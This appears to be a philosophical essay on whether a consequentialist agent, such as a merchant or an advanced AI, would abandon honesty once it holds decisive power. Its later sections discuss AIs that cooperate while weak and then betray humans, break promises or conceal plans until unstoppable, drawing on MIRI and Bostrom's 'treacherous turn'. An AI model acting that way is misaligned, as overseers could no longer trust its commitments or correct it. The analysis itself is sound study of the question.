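# Whether a powerful consequentialist agent would keep or discard the honesty it chose for its consequences

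## Honesty as a means: the question and the ideas it needs

An agent that cares only about results can have good reason to be honest. People do business with, confide in and help those they trust, and an agent that lies whenever a lie looks useful will probably lose most of these benefits in the end. It may therefore get better results if it stops weighing each lie on its merits and becomes an agent that does not lie at all. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have worked out several versions of this reasoning. In each, the reasons for honesty depend on the agent's circumstances, which raises the question of whether the agent would stay honest when those circumstances change.

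Suppose a merchant used to cheat her customers when she thought she could get away with it. She lost trade, saw why, and trained herself out of the habit. For twenty years she has told the truth without calculating, and has prospered by it. Now she owns every shop in the city, as well as the courts and newspapers. Nobody can find out that she has lied or punish her for it, and she has no rival who could take her customers. Does she stay honest?

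Philosophers have long asked similar questions. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, murder the king and take the throne. Glaucon contends that no one with such a ring would remain just. Thomas Hobbes answered a similar challenge in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks' text). A character he calls the Fool holds that breaking a covenant can be reasonable when it benefits the breaker, above all when the gain is so large that he can disregard "the power of other men". Hobbes replied that nobody can protect himself without allies, and a man who openly says it is reasonable to deceive his allies can keep them only through their mistakes, which he cannot count on. Nor can he reasonably expect to win a crown by treachery, and if he does, he teaches others to try the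 same on him.

Both halves of the reply assume that the deceiver still needs other people or has reason to fear them. Hobbes argued that it is unreasonable to *attempt* to get beyond their reach, but that does not settle what reason would require of someone already there. The merchant's case also differs from the shepherd's and the Fool's because they are considering particular crimes, while the question about her is whether she would keep a settled trait. The argument that she would not rests on five premises, and assessing them requires distinctions that ordinary talk about honesty blurs.

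### Judging by outcomes and deciding by outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. In its most familiar form, the right act is the available act with the best outcome. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, added that pleasure is the only good and that everyone's pleasure counts equally, but a consequentialist can reject both additions. On the classic view, when breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of the effect on the people who relied on it, not merely because someone made the promise. W. D. Ross objected that a utilitarian must then break a promise whenever doing so would produce even slightly more happiness than keeping it.

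The definition is broad enough to include egoism, and even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, which the encyclopedia gives as an example of an absurd view that is still consequentialist. Here, "consequentialist" will also mean any agent that chooses by outcomes, whatever it values. Since no agent can see the future, in practice it chooses by expected outcomes, weighting the value of each possible result by its probability.

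Critics have often objected that nobody could work out all the consequences of every act. Most consequentialists reply that they are offering a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for deciding what to do. An investor who judges investments purely by their total return may still do best by following a simple rule, such as buying an index fund. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus before every moral judgement. Calculation takes time and people get it wrong, so calculating can have worse consequences than following a rule.

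The moral philosopher Brad Hooker observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that the simplest form of consequentialism uses outcomes both to decide what to do and to judge which acts are right. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he argues that consequentialists should instead decide mostly by rules, though he warns of trouble for those who then leave rules out of their standard for judging acts.

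A consequentialist who has chosen a decision procedure can later use the same standard to compare procedures again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a strength, since it lets people refine their ways of deciding as circumstances change. But the merchant chose "never lie" because it had better consequences than the alternatives, and owning the city changes almost every term in that comparison. Sidgwick allowed that an elite who calculate better than other people might decide by utility directly, as an "esoteric morality", and a very powerful agent could easily come to think of itself as that elite.

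### Acquiring, having, acting on and keeping a disposition

A disposition is a settled tendency to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. A thing can have a disposition without showing it, as glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. An honesty disposition is a settled tendency to keep promises and not to lie or deceive, without weighing the consequences each time.

Hobbes distinguished between a just person and a just act. In his view, a righteous man is still righteous after "one or a few unjust actions" that come from sudden passion or a mistake, and an unrighteous man does not become righteous by behaving well out of fear. A record of honest acts therefore does not prove that someone is honest. A merchant who tells the truth only because inspectors are around has no honesty to discard when they leave, so the question applies only to someone who has really become honest.

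We need to judge four things about her honesty separately. *Acquiring* it took her some months, and was sensible if it led to a better life than the alternatives open to her then. *Having* it is a lasting state that has effects even on days when nothing tempts her, because customers can often sense what sort of person they are dealing with. She *acts on* it one afternoon when she points out the crack in a jar to a buyer who had missed it. She *keeps* it, mostly by doing nothing, for as long as she could change and does not.

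One of these can be good without the others being good. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) describes a person who trains himself to help at once in emergencies, without stopping to deliberate. Sometimes his prompt help will do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. It can still be right to develop the disposition, because he would do worse without it, and nobody can train himself to respond promptly only when promptness is best. But Railton counts the harmful acts as wrong by the outcome standard, even though they come from a good disposition.

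Keeping the disposition raises an issue that the emergency case does not, because the circumstances in an emergency that justify the disposition stay the same. For the merchant, the conditions that made honesty beneficial have changed. Even if it was rational for her to become honest, it may not be rational for her to tell the truth today or to remain honest tomorrow. Much of the disagreement among philosophers in this area is about whether the first conclusion can support the other two.

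### Lying, misleading and breaking promises

Christian Miller, a philosopher who studies character, says in Wake Forest University's *Here's the truth. Honesty is getting harder* (2026) that honesty rules out stealing, cheating, hypocrisy and self-deception as well as lying. The parts that matter for the merchant are not asserting falsehoods, not misleading people, and keeping promises.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies by this definition when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

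A person can mislead without saying anything false. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of John, who asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, although she went out with him the night before. PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading* gives the older case of Saint Athanasius. His pursuers, who did not recognise him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied "Not far away" and rowed on. Some philosophers count such statements as lies, but the traditional definition does not. This difference matters for any claim that an agent would "stay honest", since a clever agent could follow a strict rule against false assertion and still deceive people with well-chosen truths.

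Promise-keeping is also distinct from truthfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a passage in which Aristotle distinguishes the man who keeps his agreements from the truthful man and treats keeping agreements as a matter of justice. A person can make a promise sincerely and break it a year later without ever having lied. Any fault lies in breaking the promise. A promiser can therefore benefit from a promise before she has to keep it, and her position may change greatly in the interval.

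That gap makes promises the natural test for whether a past reason still binds, which is why most of the philosophical cases concern them. Hobbes's answer to the Fool includes one such case, in which one party has already performed and the question is why the other should now do his part. But conclusions about promises may not carry over to lying, because an agent could keep every promise it made while it was weak, make no new ones, and lie freely from then on.

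Philosophers also disagree about what makes a promise binding. Hobbes held that verbal bonds get their strength from "Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture", so on his account they would not bind someone powerful enough to break them without fear. Others, among them Joseph Raz and David Owens, think that people can place themselves under an obligation directly, by promising. If they are right, the merchant still owes what she promised, but a thoroughgoing consequentialist would decide whether to pay by considering the consequences.

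### Means and ends

Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it for what it brings. In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asks rhetorically whether people esteem fidelity and veracity "solely on account of their tendency to promote the good of society". He then considers whether every duty is also in each person's own interest. Honesty might therefore be a means to the common good or to the honest person's own good, which can differ, and in either case it has instrumental value only while it serves that end.

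A consequentialist need not treat honesty purely as a means. Some hold that knowledge is good in itself, or that false belief is bad in itself. On either view, every successful deception does some harm, even if nobody discovers it and however powerful the deceiver is. A large enough gain would still outweigh that harm.

The line between means and ends is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach tells him that to win he must care more about the play itself. He comes to love many things about tennis for their own sake, and plays better. His devotion is real, but he would have dropped the effort if it had not worked. Railton built his picture of a consequentialist life on such conditional commitments. *The Alienation Objection*, an essay on utilitarian ethics, says that there is no deep error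 in regarding a hobby as merely useful, but that people matter in their own right. It is not obvious whether honesty can be regarded as merely useful, like a hobby, or matters in its own right, as people do.

### Decisive power and the ability to change oneself

In this report, an agent has decisive power when no other agent or group can detect what it does, punish it or outcompete it. Glaucon's ring gives the shepherd only concealment, so he could still lose a war or run out of money. Writers on advanced AI use a related term, "decisive strategic advantage", which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority for complete world domination. The entry adds that what counts as enough depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks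 as well as present ones. By that measure, the merchant's power is decisive only if nobody outside the city can reach her.

An agent with such power could still make mistakes, and it might still want things it could not get by force. Miller thinks the greatest incentive to be honest comes from close relationships, which dishonesty undermines.

To discard a disposition, an agent must also be able to change itself. People can do this, but slowly and indirectly. The tennis player could not simply decide to love the game; he had to practise attending to it until he did. Railton remarks that it is easier to say "I'm sorry" than to say it and mean it, because in the short run people control their behaviour better than their motives. A program with access to its own code, or to the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, could perhaps remove a disposition in a single step if it knew what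 to change, or build a successor that never had it.

### Selfish, benevolent and alien goals

The question also applies to agents that aren't selfish. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2017) that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis", so a very capable agent might want almost anything. An agent devoted to increasing the number of goats in Texas would have reason to deal honestly with ranchers as long as it needed them. After that, its position would be much like the merchant's.

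A benevolent agent faces the same question, perhaps more sharply. People already tell lies for the good of others. They reassure the dying, and most would think it justified to lie to the Gestapo about where a Jew was hiding. Philosophers who object to utilitarianism often use cases in which an act serves a good end and is certain to stay secret. In the best known, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs, and no one will ever find out. The secrecy matters because in an ordinary hospital the discovery of such a killing would do great harm, which gives a utilitarian a reason to refrain. An agent with decisive power could normally count on this kind of secrecy. If it were benevolent, it would see every helpful lie it didn't tell as a loss to the people it cares about, and it might conclude that staying honest was self-indulgent.

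## The argument that power would lead the agent to discard its honesty

The case for expecting the merchant to give up her honesty has five premises:

- *Ground*: The agent has its honesty disposition only because having it leads to better outcomes.
- *Power*: Decisive power removes those benefits.
- *Awareness*: The agent notices that the benefits have gone.
- *Ability*: The agent can change the disposition.
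- *Revision*: An agent that notices this, is able to change the disposition, and has no other reason to keep it will drop it.

Suppose all five premises are true of the merchant. By Ground, her only reason for being honest was the benefits of honesty, and by Power those benefits are gone, so she has no reason left to keep the disposition. By Awareness she knows this, and by Ability she can drop the disposition. She therefore meets every condition in Revision, so she will drop her honesty. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks she would stay honest has to reject at least one premise.

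Ground and Power are both stronger claims than they look. Ground has to describe the merchant's current reasons for being honest, not how she became honest. If she began telling the truth for the sake of trade but, like Railton's tennis player, has come to care about honesty for its own sake, she still has a reason to be honest after the trade stops mattering. Power has to hold for every benefit of the disposition. One is that a fixed habit of honesty saves the agent from misjudging which lies would benefit her, and owning the city does not obviously make the merchant a better judge of that.

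### Where the premises are open to doubt

Someone who rejects Ground thinks the agent has a reason to be honest besides the results. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) describes an agent that accepts a prohibition on lying. It refrains from any act that would be a lie, even if refraining will foreseeably lead it to tell five lies later. Since this agent does not consider outcomes when deciding whether to lie, a change in the outcomes gives it no reason to start lying.

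A consequentialist might even make itself care about keeping its word. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent can miss good deals if its partners do not trust it to do its part. It might therefore adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it had done so. Ground would be true of that agent before the change and false afterwards.

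Human introspection gives mixed evidence about Ground. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) asks whether human honesty depends on a slim chance of exposure, and has a pessimist and an optimist debate the question. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist infers that nothing would hold back a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it could find lies that nobody could possibly catch. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, yet will openly disagree with people who he knows will think less of him for it. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of disapproval. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.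 One person's account of his own motives cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that an agent can fear getting caught without that fear being its only reason for honesty.

The argument is most plausible when the agent is far more powerful than everyone else. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* models two sides weighing a peaceful bargain against the costs of fighting. It sets aside AI systems dramatically stronger than humanity, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and the model then applies no more than it does to people stepping on ant-hills. But an agent may never be sure that it is so far ahead. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think there is a significant probability that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, which could be watching it.

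The merchant could hardly fail to notice that she owns a city, but she may not notice that lying would now benefit her, because her habit is not to consider whether a lie would. She could still review the habit as a whole without working out the benefit of any particular lie. *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on AI, gives a reason to expect a capable agent to notice the change eventually. If deceiving people would further an agent's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at taking advantage of such facts.

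The agent might also lack Ability. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without rivals could have bound itself not to develop some technology, and that the commitment would still hold after the technology became convenient. An agent might bind itself to honesty in the same way. It could still build a successor that lacks the disposition, but it might fail to give the successor its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that secretly wants the next model to share its goals. The AI's developers had failed to give it the goals they intended, and it is unclear why the AI would do better with its successor.

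Most of the philosophical dispute is about Revision. It seems like common sense as a claim about means. If the road to market floods, the merchant takes another road. Bostrom likewise expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more. Yet some philosophers hold that a good reason for adopting a plan or a disposition can also be a reason to stick to it after it has stopped being useful. For them, the merchant's past commitment may be the "other reason" that Revision assumes she lacks.

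Revision also has a more mundane problem. An agent with no reason to keep a habit may have no reason to drop it either, if lying would gain it nothing or if changing is a lot of trouble. And the benefits of honesty could shrink a great deal without disappearing. To deal with such cases, we need to compare how much the agent still benefits from honesty with how much it would gain by lying and how much trouble it would be to change.

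### A test for keeping the disposition

Four quantities matter, each an expected total over the agent's whole future. T is the benefit of being trusted. J is the loss the agent avoids by not relying on its own judgement about when to lie. C is the cost of changing the disposition, and G is the gain from the lies it forgoes. The agent does at least as well by its own standards if it stays honest whenever

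T + J + C ≥ G.

C is on the left because an agent avoids it by staying as it is. G includes only the gains from lies that would benefit the agent. An agent deciding case by case would also tell some lies that backfired, and J is the loss from those mistakes. So G minus J is roughly what the agent could expect to gain from lying, before subtracting the loss of trust and the loss from changing.

Some invented numbers show how power could alter the result:

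| | T | J | C | G | Does the agent stay honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Yes: 140 is more than 40 |
| Powerful agent | 5 | unknown | 1 | 60 | Only if J is at least 54 |

For the weak agent, trust alone is worth more than all the lies it forgoes, so it would stay honest even if its judgement were perfect and it could change itself without difficulty. The powerful agent gains little from trust, can change itself easily, and has more lies it could benefit from telling. If J is still 30, the left side is only 36 and the agent drops its honesty. The result now depends on J and whatever remains of T.

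We can express doubts about Power as a larger T. Suppose the powerful agent thinks there is a 10% chance that others can still detect its lies, in which case trust is worth 100 to it, as before. Its expected T is then 14.5 instead of 5, and J needs to be only 44.5. Power could also raise or lower J. A ruler has less to fear from being caught in a lie, but her mistakes affect the whole city and nobody can correct them.

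G may not rise with power, either. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains that beyond a certain level of capability an agent can take by force what it previously had to get through trade and cooperation. It can then also take much of what it might have got by lying. If G fell to 30, a J of 30 would be more than enough to keep the agent honest. Promises are different because they can commit an agent to handing over something it now has the power to keep, and G grows with the size of the promise.

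### Promises from an AI that is still weak

The fullest recent statement of the argument for AI is *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (2025), part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes a young AI that does not care what humans want, but that humans could still shut down. The humans offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to later devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that people would find wonderful.

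MIRI expects the AI to break such a deal. It doubts that an AI would value promise-keeping for its own sake, because it regards human honour as an accident of evolution. It also argues that the AI would have no practical reason to keep its word. Nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking the deal, so T in the test has fallen to almost nothing. Keeping the deal would mean giving up a large share of everything the AI could have, so G is enormous.

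Both sides would gain from the deal, which gives the AI a reason to find a way of binding itself, but people could not tell whether it had done so. MIRI's *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* considers a case where the reason is very strong, because a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. MIRI grants, for the sake of argument, that the first AI could bind itself. Even so, as far as people could tell, it might keep the deal, or it might gain control of the Earth and then decide, looking back, "that the commitment was foolish and useless". The AI could offer tools for checking its sincerity, but people could not tell whether the tools worked. MIRI also argues that if people treat deal-keepers and betrayers alike, an AI gains nothing by being a deal-keeper. Agents able to read and verify each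 other's minds could escape this problem, but humans cannot read an AI well enough.

MIRI's account goes further than Power. Power allows that real honesty was worth having while the agent was weak, whereas MIRI holds that only the appearance of honesty would ever have been useful. MIRI compares the AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who cannot tell a working car from a broken one. A calculating agent in that position would have no reason to become honest. The merchant's customers were better placed to tell whether she was honest, because they dealt with her for years.

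MIRI compares gaining supremacy over another party to reaching the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who will meet again can punish a betrayal, which gives each a reason to cooperate. But if they know there are exactly ten rounds, either can betray the other in the tenth without fear of reprisal. MIRI gives the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. It acknowledges that some Europeans mostly kept such deals, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters, so the historical cases show that supremacy can make betrayal safe, but not that the powerful always betray. MIRI would expect fewer exceptions among AIs, because it does not think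 they would share the human sense of honour.

Even people who favour deals with AIs mostly accept the practical point. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects powerful AIs with open-ended ambitions to ignore an offer and try to take over. It therefore proposes to pay AIs that are still too weak to have much chance of succeeding, in return for help such as revealing that their goals differ from what their developers intended. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that people underrate the problem of AI promises that nobody can verify in the short term, and recommends prioritising deals that the parties can complete soon. These writers would like deals to work, so their agreement is some evidence for the point, though they start from much the same picture of AI as MIRI. Goldstein reaches a similar view from the study of war, where two sides struggle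 to make a credible bargain when one is growing more powerful, because both can expect the terms to change.

### Agents that change and agents that were pretending

Bostrom had described the danger years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he considered an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying them. He calls this kind of change the "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a 2014 excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

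Bostrom gives more than one way this could happen. The AI might have planned it from the start and behaved well only to gain strength, or it might discover a new way to reach its goal. As an example of the second, he imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If nobody can stop it, it acts at once. Otherwise, it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

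The AI that planned its betrayal was never honest, and it stops pretending when it becomes powerful. The sponsor's AI is closer to the merchant, because it starts with no plan to betray anyone and changes when it learns something. But it had no settled tendency to behave well without weighing the results, and behaved well only because that was the best method it knew. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a similar attitude to honesty, in which "honesty is the best policy" is a rule of thumb with exceptions that an AI will probably exploit. An agent with that attitude can tell its first profitable lie without any change in its character, whereas the merchant's character would have to change first.

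MIRI allows that an AI could be sincere much as the merchant is. A weaker AI might genuinely wish to make a promise, but MIRI thinks we should regard the smarter AI it becomes as a different person who is not necessarily bound by it, just as most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at age four. MIRI itself advises caution with this analogy, and it does not fit the merchant well. Unlike a four-year-old, who hardly understands what she is promising, the merchant understood perfectly well, and we generally hold adults to promises they made when they were poorer or weaker. The analogy supports discarding honesty only if the agent has gained a new understanding of its promise as well as more power.

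While they are weak, the pretender and the sincere agent may behave identically. A perfect lie detector would expose the pretender from the start but clear the sincere agent, who believes, perhaps wrongly, that she will stay honest. MIRI similarly argues that knowing whether an AI believes it will keep a deal is not enough, because one would also have to work out how the superintelligence it later becomes would decide. But the sincere agent's betrayal is also less certain. The pretender needs only an opportunity, while the sincere agent has to notice that her honesty no longer has the best consequences, find a way to change it and be willing to do so.

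## Railton's sophisticated consequentialist and commitments open to review

The argument applies to the merchant only if she tells the truth even when she can see that a lie would benefit her, and is also willing to give up truth-telling altogether once it stops serving her ends. It isn't obvious that one person can do both, but Railton described someone who could. He was writing about love and friendship, defending consequentialism against the charge that it estranges people from those they love, but most of his account also applies to honesty.

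### Why Juan was wrong to visit Linda

Railton contrasts two husbands. John takes wonderful care of his wife. When a friend remarks on it, he explains that people should help those they are specially well placed to help, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. She might be hurt to hear it. Juan, asked about his care for his wife Linda, says he loves her and even likes her. He doesn't mention the wider world until the friend presses him about needier people. He then adds that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out.

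John decides much as *subjective consequentialism* requires, which is that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which available act would do the most good and then try to do it. *Objective consequentialism* is a standard for judging acts by their actual outcomes, and leaves open how people should decide. Juan may be what Railton calls a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone committed to leading the life with the best outcomes but not to any particular way of making decisions. If calculating makes such a person's life go worse by that standard, they will calculate less.

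In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart, and they usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the donation would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could stay at home if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

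As with emergencies, Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may still have the character he ought to have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Juan does 1,000 units of good in his life, and that the money he spends on trips like this one could have done 20 more elsewhere. A Juan detached enough to send the money would gain those 20 units but lose 100 others, because he would become more cynical and self-centred. A third Juan, just as devoted but able to make an exception whenever a well was worth more, would do 1,020, but the example assumes that human beings cannot have such a character. So the best character Juan can have sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

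Some consequentialists would avoid this split verdict by calling an act right whenever it comes from the best character, but Railton rejects that view. If the merchant's honest acts were right simply because they came from a good disposition, she would have no reason to regret forgoing a lie. On Railton's account, she acts wrongly whenever she tells a truth that does more harm than a lie would have done, and she accepts this because the disposition is worth having. She therefore always has some reason to look for a disposition that leads her to do less of this harm.

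### Firm in each case, open to review as a whole

Railton says that Juan's motives meet a "counterfactual condition". Juan doesn't ordinarily act for the sake of doing right, but he would seek a different sort of life if he thought his own morally indefensible. The condition applies to his way of life as a whole, so he can still meet it when he makes a trip he knows is not for the best.

Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, compares the condition to a monitor that regulates a person's desires rather than her individual acts. In one example, a woman whose ultimate aim is her own happiness answers a distraught friend's call at 3 a.m., although she would be happier asleep. The monitor doesn't intervene. It does so only if the friendship as a whole is clearly making her unhappy, and then it changes what she wants. Her dispositions will therefore change with her circumstances.

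The merchant could be this kind of agent. She points out the crack in the jar because she doesn't reconsider her honesty at the counter. But buying up the city affects her whole case for being honest, and if she meets the counterfactual condition, she will look for another way to live once she sees that. Awareness and Revision require this combination. So even twenty years of resisting temptation is poor evidence of whether her honesty would survive a review, because none of those temptations prompted one.

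It is less clear how strict the review would be. Railton requires only that Juan think his life "morally defensible", which might fall short of the best. A merchant with that standard might stay honest at a modest loss. But Railton also describes a sophisticated hedonist, who would not act as he does unless it were compatible with the happiest life available to him, and that standard allows no such shortfall. Railton adds that people can only try to meet the condition, partly because they have imperfect information.

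How often to hold a review also matters. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, argues that someone who reviews her friendships too often will spoil them, while someone who almost never does will stay loyal even when this does absurd harm. He compares her to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, except that she must be able to untie herself. Similarly, soldiers train to obey without question, yet a good soldier should recognise the rare order he ought to question, which his training doesn't teach him to identify. Woodcock thinks people have to rely on a kind of intuition here. That intuition may be unreliable in ordinary cases, but the merchant's case isn't ordinary. Chappell says that a competent agent starts to deliberate when she meets novel circumstances that her habits don't fit,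 and owning the shops, the courts and the newspapers is surely such a circumstance.

On review, the merchant could also keep part of her honesty and discard the rest. Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, argues that people should apply the counterfactual condition to their general disposition to have friends, not to each friendship, because being ready to drop any friend who was no longer optimal would ruin all their friendships. Woodcock replies that someone whose friend asks for help embezzling money from investors may have to end that friendship but need not give up having friends. The merchant might likewise stay honest with her family and start lying to her customers. Woodcock traces Mason's all-or-nothing choice to her assumption that human nature is "rather inflexible". He doubts that people are that inflexible, and an agent that could rewrite itself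 would be more flexible than people are.

Being open to review can itself have bad consequences. Chappell borrows a case from Parfit in which some people become visibly certain to carry out their threats, even a threat to blow up their victim and themselves. They leave alone anyone who is visibly certain to ignore threats. But they can safely threaten someone who reviews her dispositions, because once threatened, she will change and comply to avoid disaster. To be safe, she would have to exempt her disposition to ignore threats from review. Honesty that is open to review has the same weakness whenever other people can foresee the review. If shop owners know that the merchant will reconsider her honesty once she owns the city, they have less reason to trust her promises and sell her their shops.

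### Railton's reasons and an agent that can rewrite itself

Railton gives several reasons for having dispositions that sometimes lead one to act wrongly. He had humans in mind, and the reasons look different for an agent that thinks very fast and can change itself at will.

The simplest reason not to deliberate about every choice is lack of time. Emergencies leave little time for it. There is also a regress, because one would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to spend on that decision. Railton escapes the regress by relying on standing dispositions to give more time to some choices than to others. A fast thinker would face fewer emergencies, and an agent with no rivals would rarely have to hurry. Both would still need some default to stop the regress, but the default need not be honesty. "Tell the truth unless a lie is obviously better" would stop it just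 as well as "never lie".

Deliberation can also defeat its own purpose. Railton mentions a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of keeping his concentration. Similarly, someone who stops to consider lying may stammer when telling the truth. These problems come from human nerves, and an agent that could redesign its own thinking could probably deliberate without them. But steadier nerves wouldn't solve John's problem, because the calculating attitude itself spoils something his wife wants from him.

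Bias and error are harder to dismiss, and are probably the most durable of Railton's reasons. A fast thinker can still be wrong, and a mind that rewrites itself may preserve the bias that led it to make the change. J measures the loss from such bias and error.

The remaining two concern self-control. Railton says that the human psyche can regulate itself only so far, and that refining a disposition has drawbacks of its own. Juan, for example, can't easily train himself to be devoted to Linda except on weekends when a village needs a well. An agent that could rewrite itself might do this easily. It could make itself honest except where a lie would be both safe and useful. The only difficulty left would be recognising those cases, which again is a matter of judgement.

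Railton also mentions rare cases in which a single exceptional act would destroy a valuable disposition, so the act might not be right after all. People have some reason to fear that a first lie would do this to their honesty. An agent that could restore its earlier state would have much less reason to fear it.

All this makes the defence of Juan's character weaker for such an agent. Railton recommends the best character *among those available*, and an agent that could rewrite itself would have many more to choose from. It might become the third Juan, who is just as devoted and still pays for the well. Apart from the risk of error, it would then need a sturdy disposition only where having the disposition did some good that its separate acts could not. Being trusted is one such good, but it is worth much less to an agent with decisive power.

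### Whether a conditional commitment is genuine

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has not escaped the original charge of alienation. Railton moves consequentialism out of Juan's motives and into the disposition that governs Juan's relationships, but they argue that the disposition is itself the problem. In their view, a relationship's "governing conditions", the terms on which a person would enter or leave it, are part of what makes it a friendship.

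In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire recount Cocking and Oakley's main example, in which an ambitious philosopher befriends a famous professor to advance his career. He now helps the professor out of affection, without thinking of his career, but he would end the relationship if it stopped serving his ambition. Cocking and Oakley deny that this is true friendship, and they think a sophisticated consequentialist's friendships have the same defect.

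Railton answered part of this in advance. He says that people confuse caring about something for its own sake with caring about it above everything else. A parent can be committed to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one commitment can prevail if they conflict. A commitment can also depend on circumstances without being something one would give up lightly; he writes, "Contingency is not expendability". In a footnote about Juan, he says that an objector must show that these particular contingencies would destroy the marriage. The contingencies come from Juan's moral character, and people often commit to each other partly because of character. Linda might love Juan less if she thought he would stay with her however much harm it did.

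Baker and Maguire give this view some support. They imagine an epidemiologist whose friends know that an outbreak could send her overseas indefinitely and at short notice. She and her friends probably won't buy a house together, but their friendship can still be valuable. Even the ambitious philosopher's friendship seems to them to have something right about it, since he does care about the professor, though it also seems to have something wrong.

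The reply works better for Juan than for the merchant. Railton says in another note that what a commitment is contingent on probably matters, and he leaves open whether commitments that depend on one's own happiness belong in the happiest lives. If the merchant's honesty depends on her profits, she is much like the ambitious philosopher, and customers who learned this could hardly admire her honesty. A benevolent ruler whose honesty depends on her people's welfare is closer to Juan, although her people might still prefer a ruler who would not lie to them for their own good.

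This dispute does not decide whether the merchant stays honest, because a review would end her commitment whether it was real honesty, as on Railton's view, or never quite honesty, as on Cocking and Oakley's. Genuine feeling might delay the change. Baker and Maguire point out that the philosopher's affection could outlast his decision that the friendship had become useless, and he would then have to work at caring less. That work is part of C, but it would be slight for an agent able to rewrite itself. The merchant's honesty would be safe from the review only if she valued it without the condition, and then Ground would be false of her.

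### What an honest disposition gives to other people

Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that consequentialists usually overlook some of an act's consequences, because they count what it brings about in its circumstances and ignore the attitude behind it. Suppose I help a new colleague move into an apartment. If I am only trying to win favour, I give only help, but if I act as a friend, I also give friendship, because I would have helped even if it had been inconvenient or I had been in a bad mood. Pettit calls the friendship a disposition-dependent consequence of the act. Similarly, I give you honesty only if I tell you the truth and would also have told it in a suitably wide range of other circumstances.

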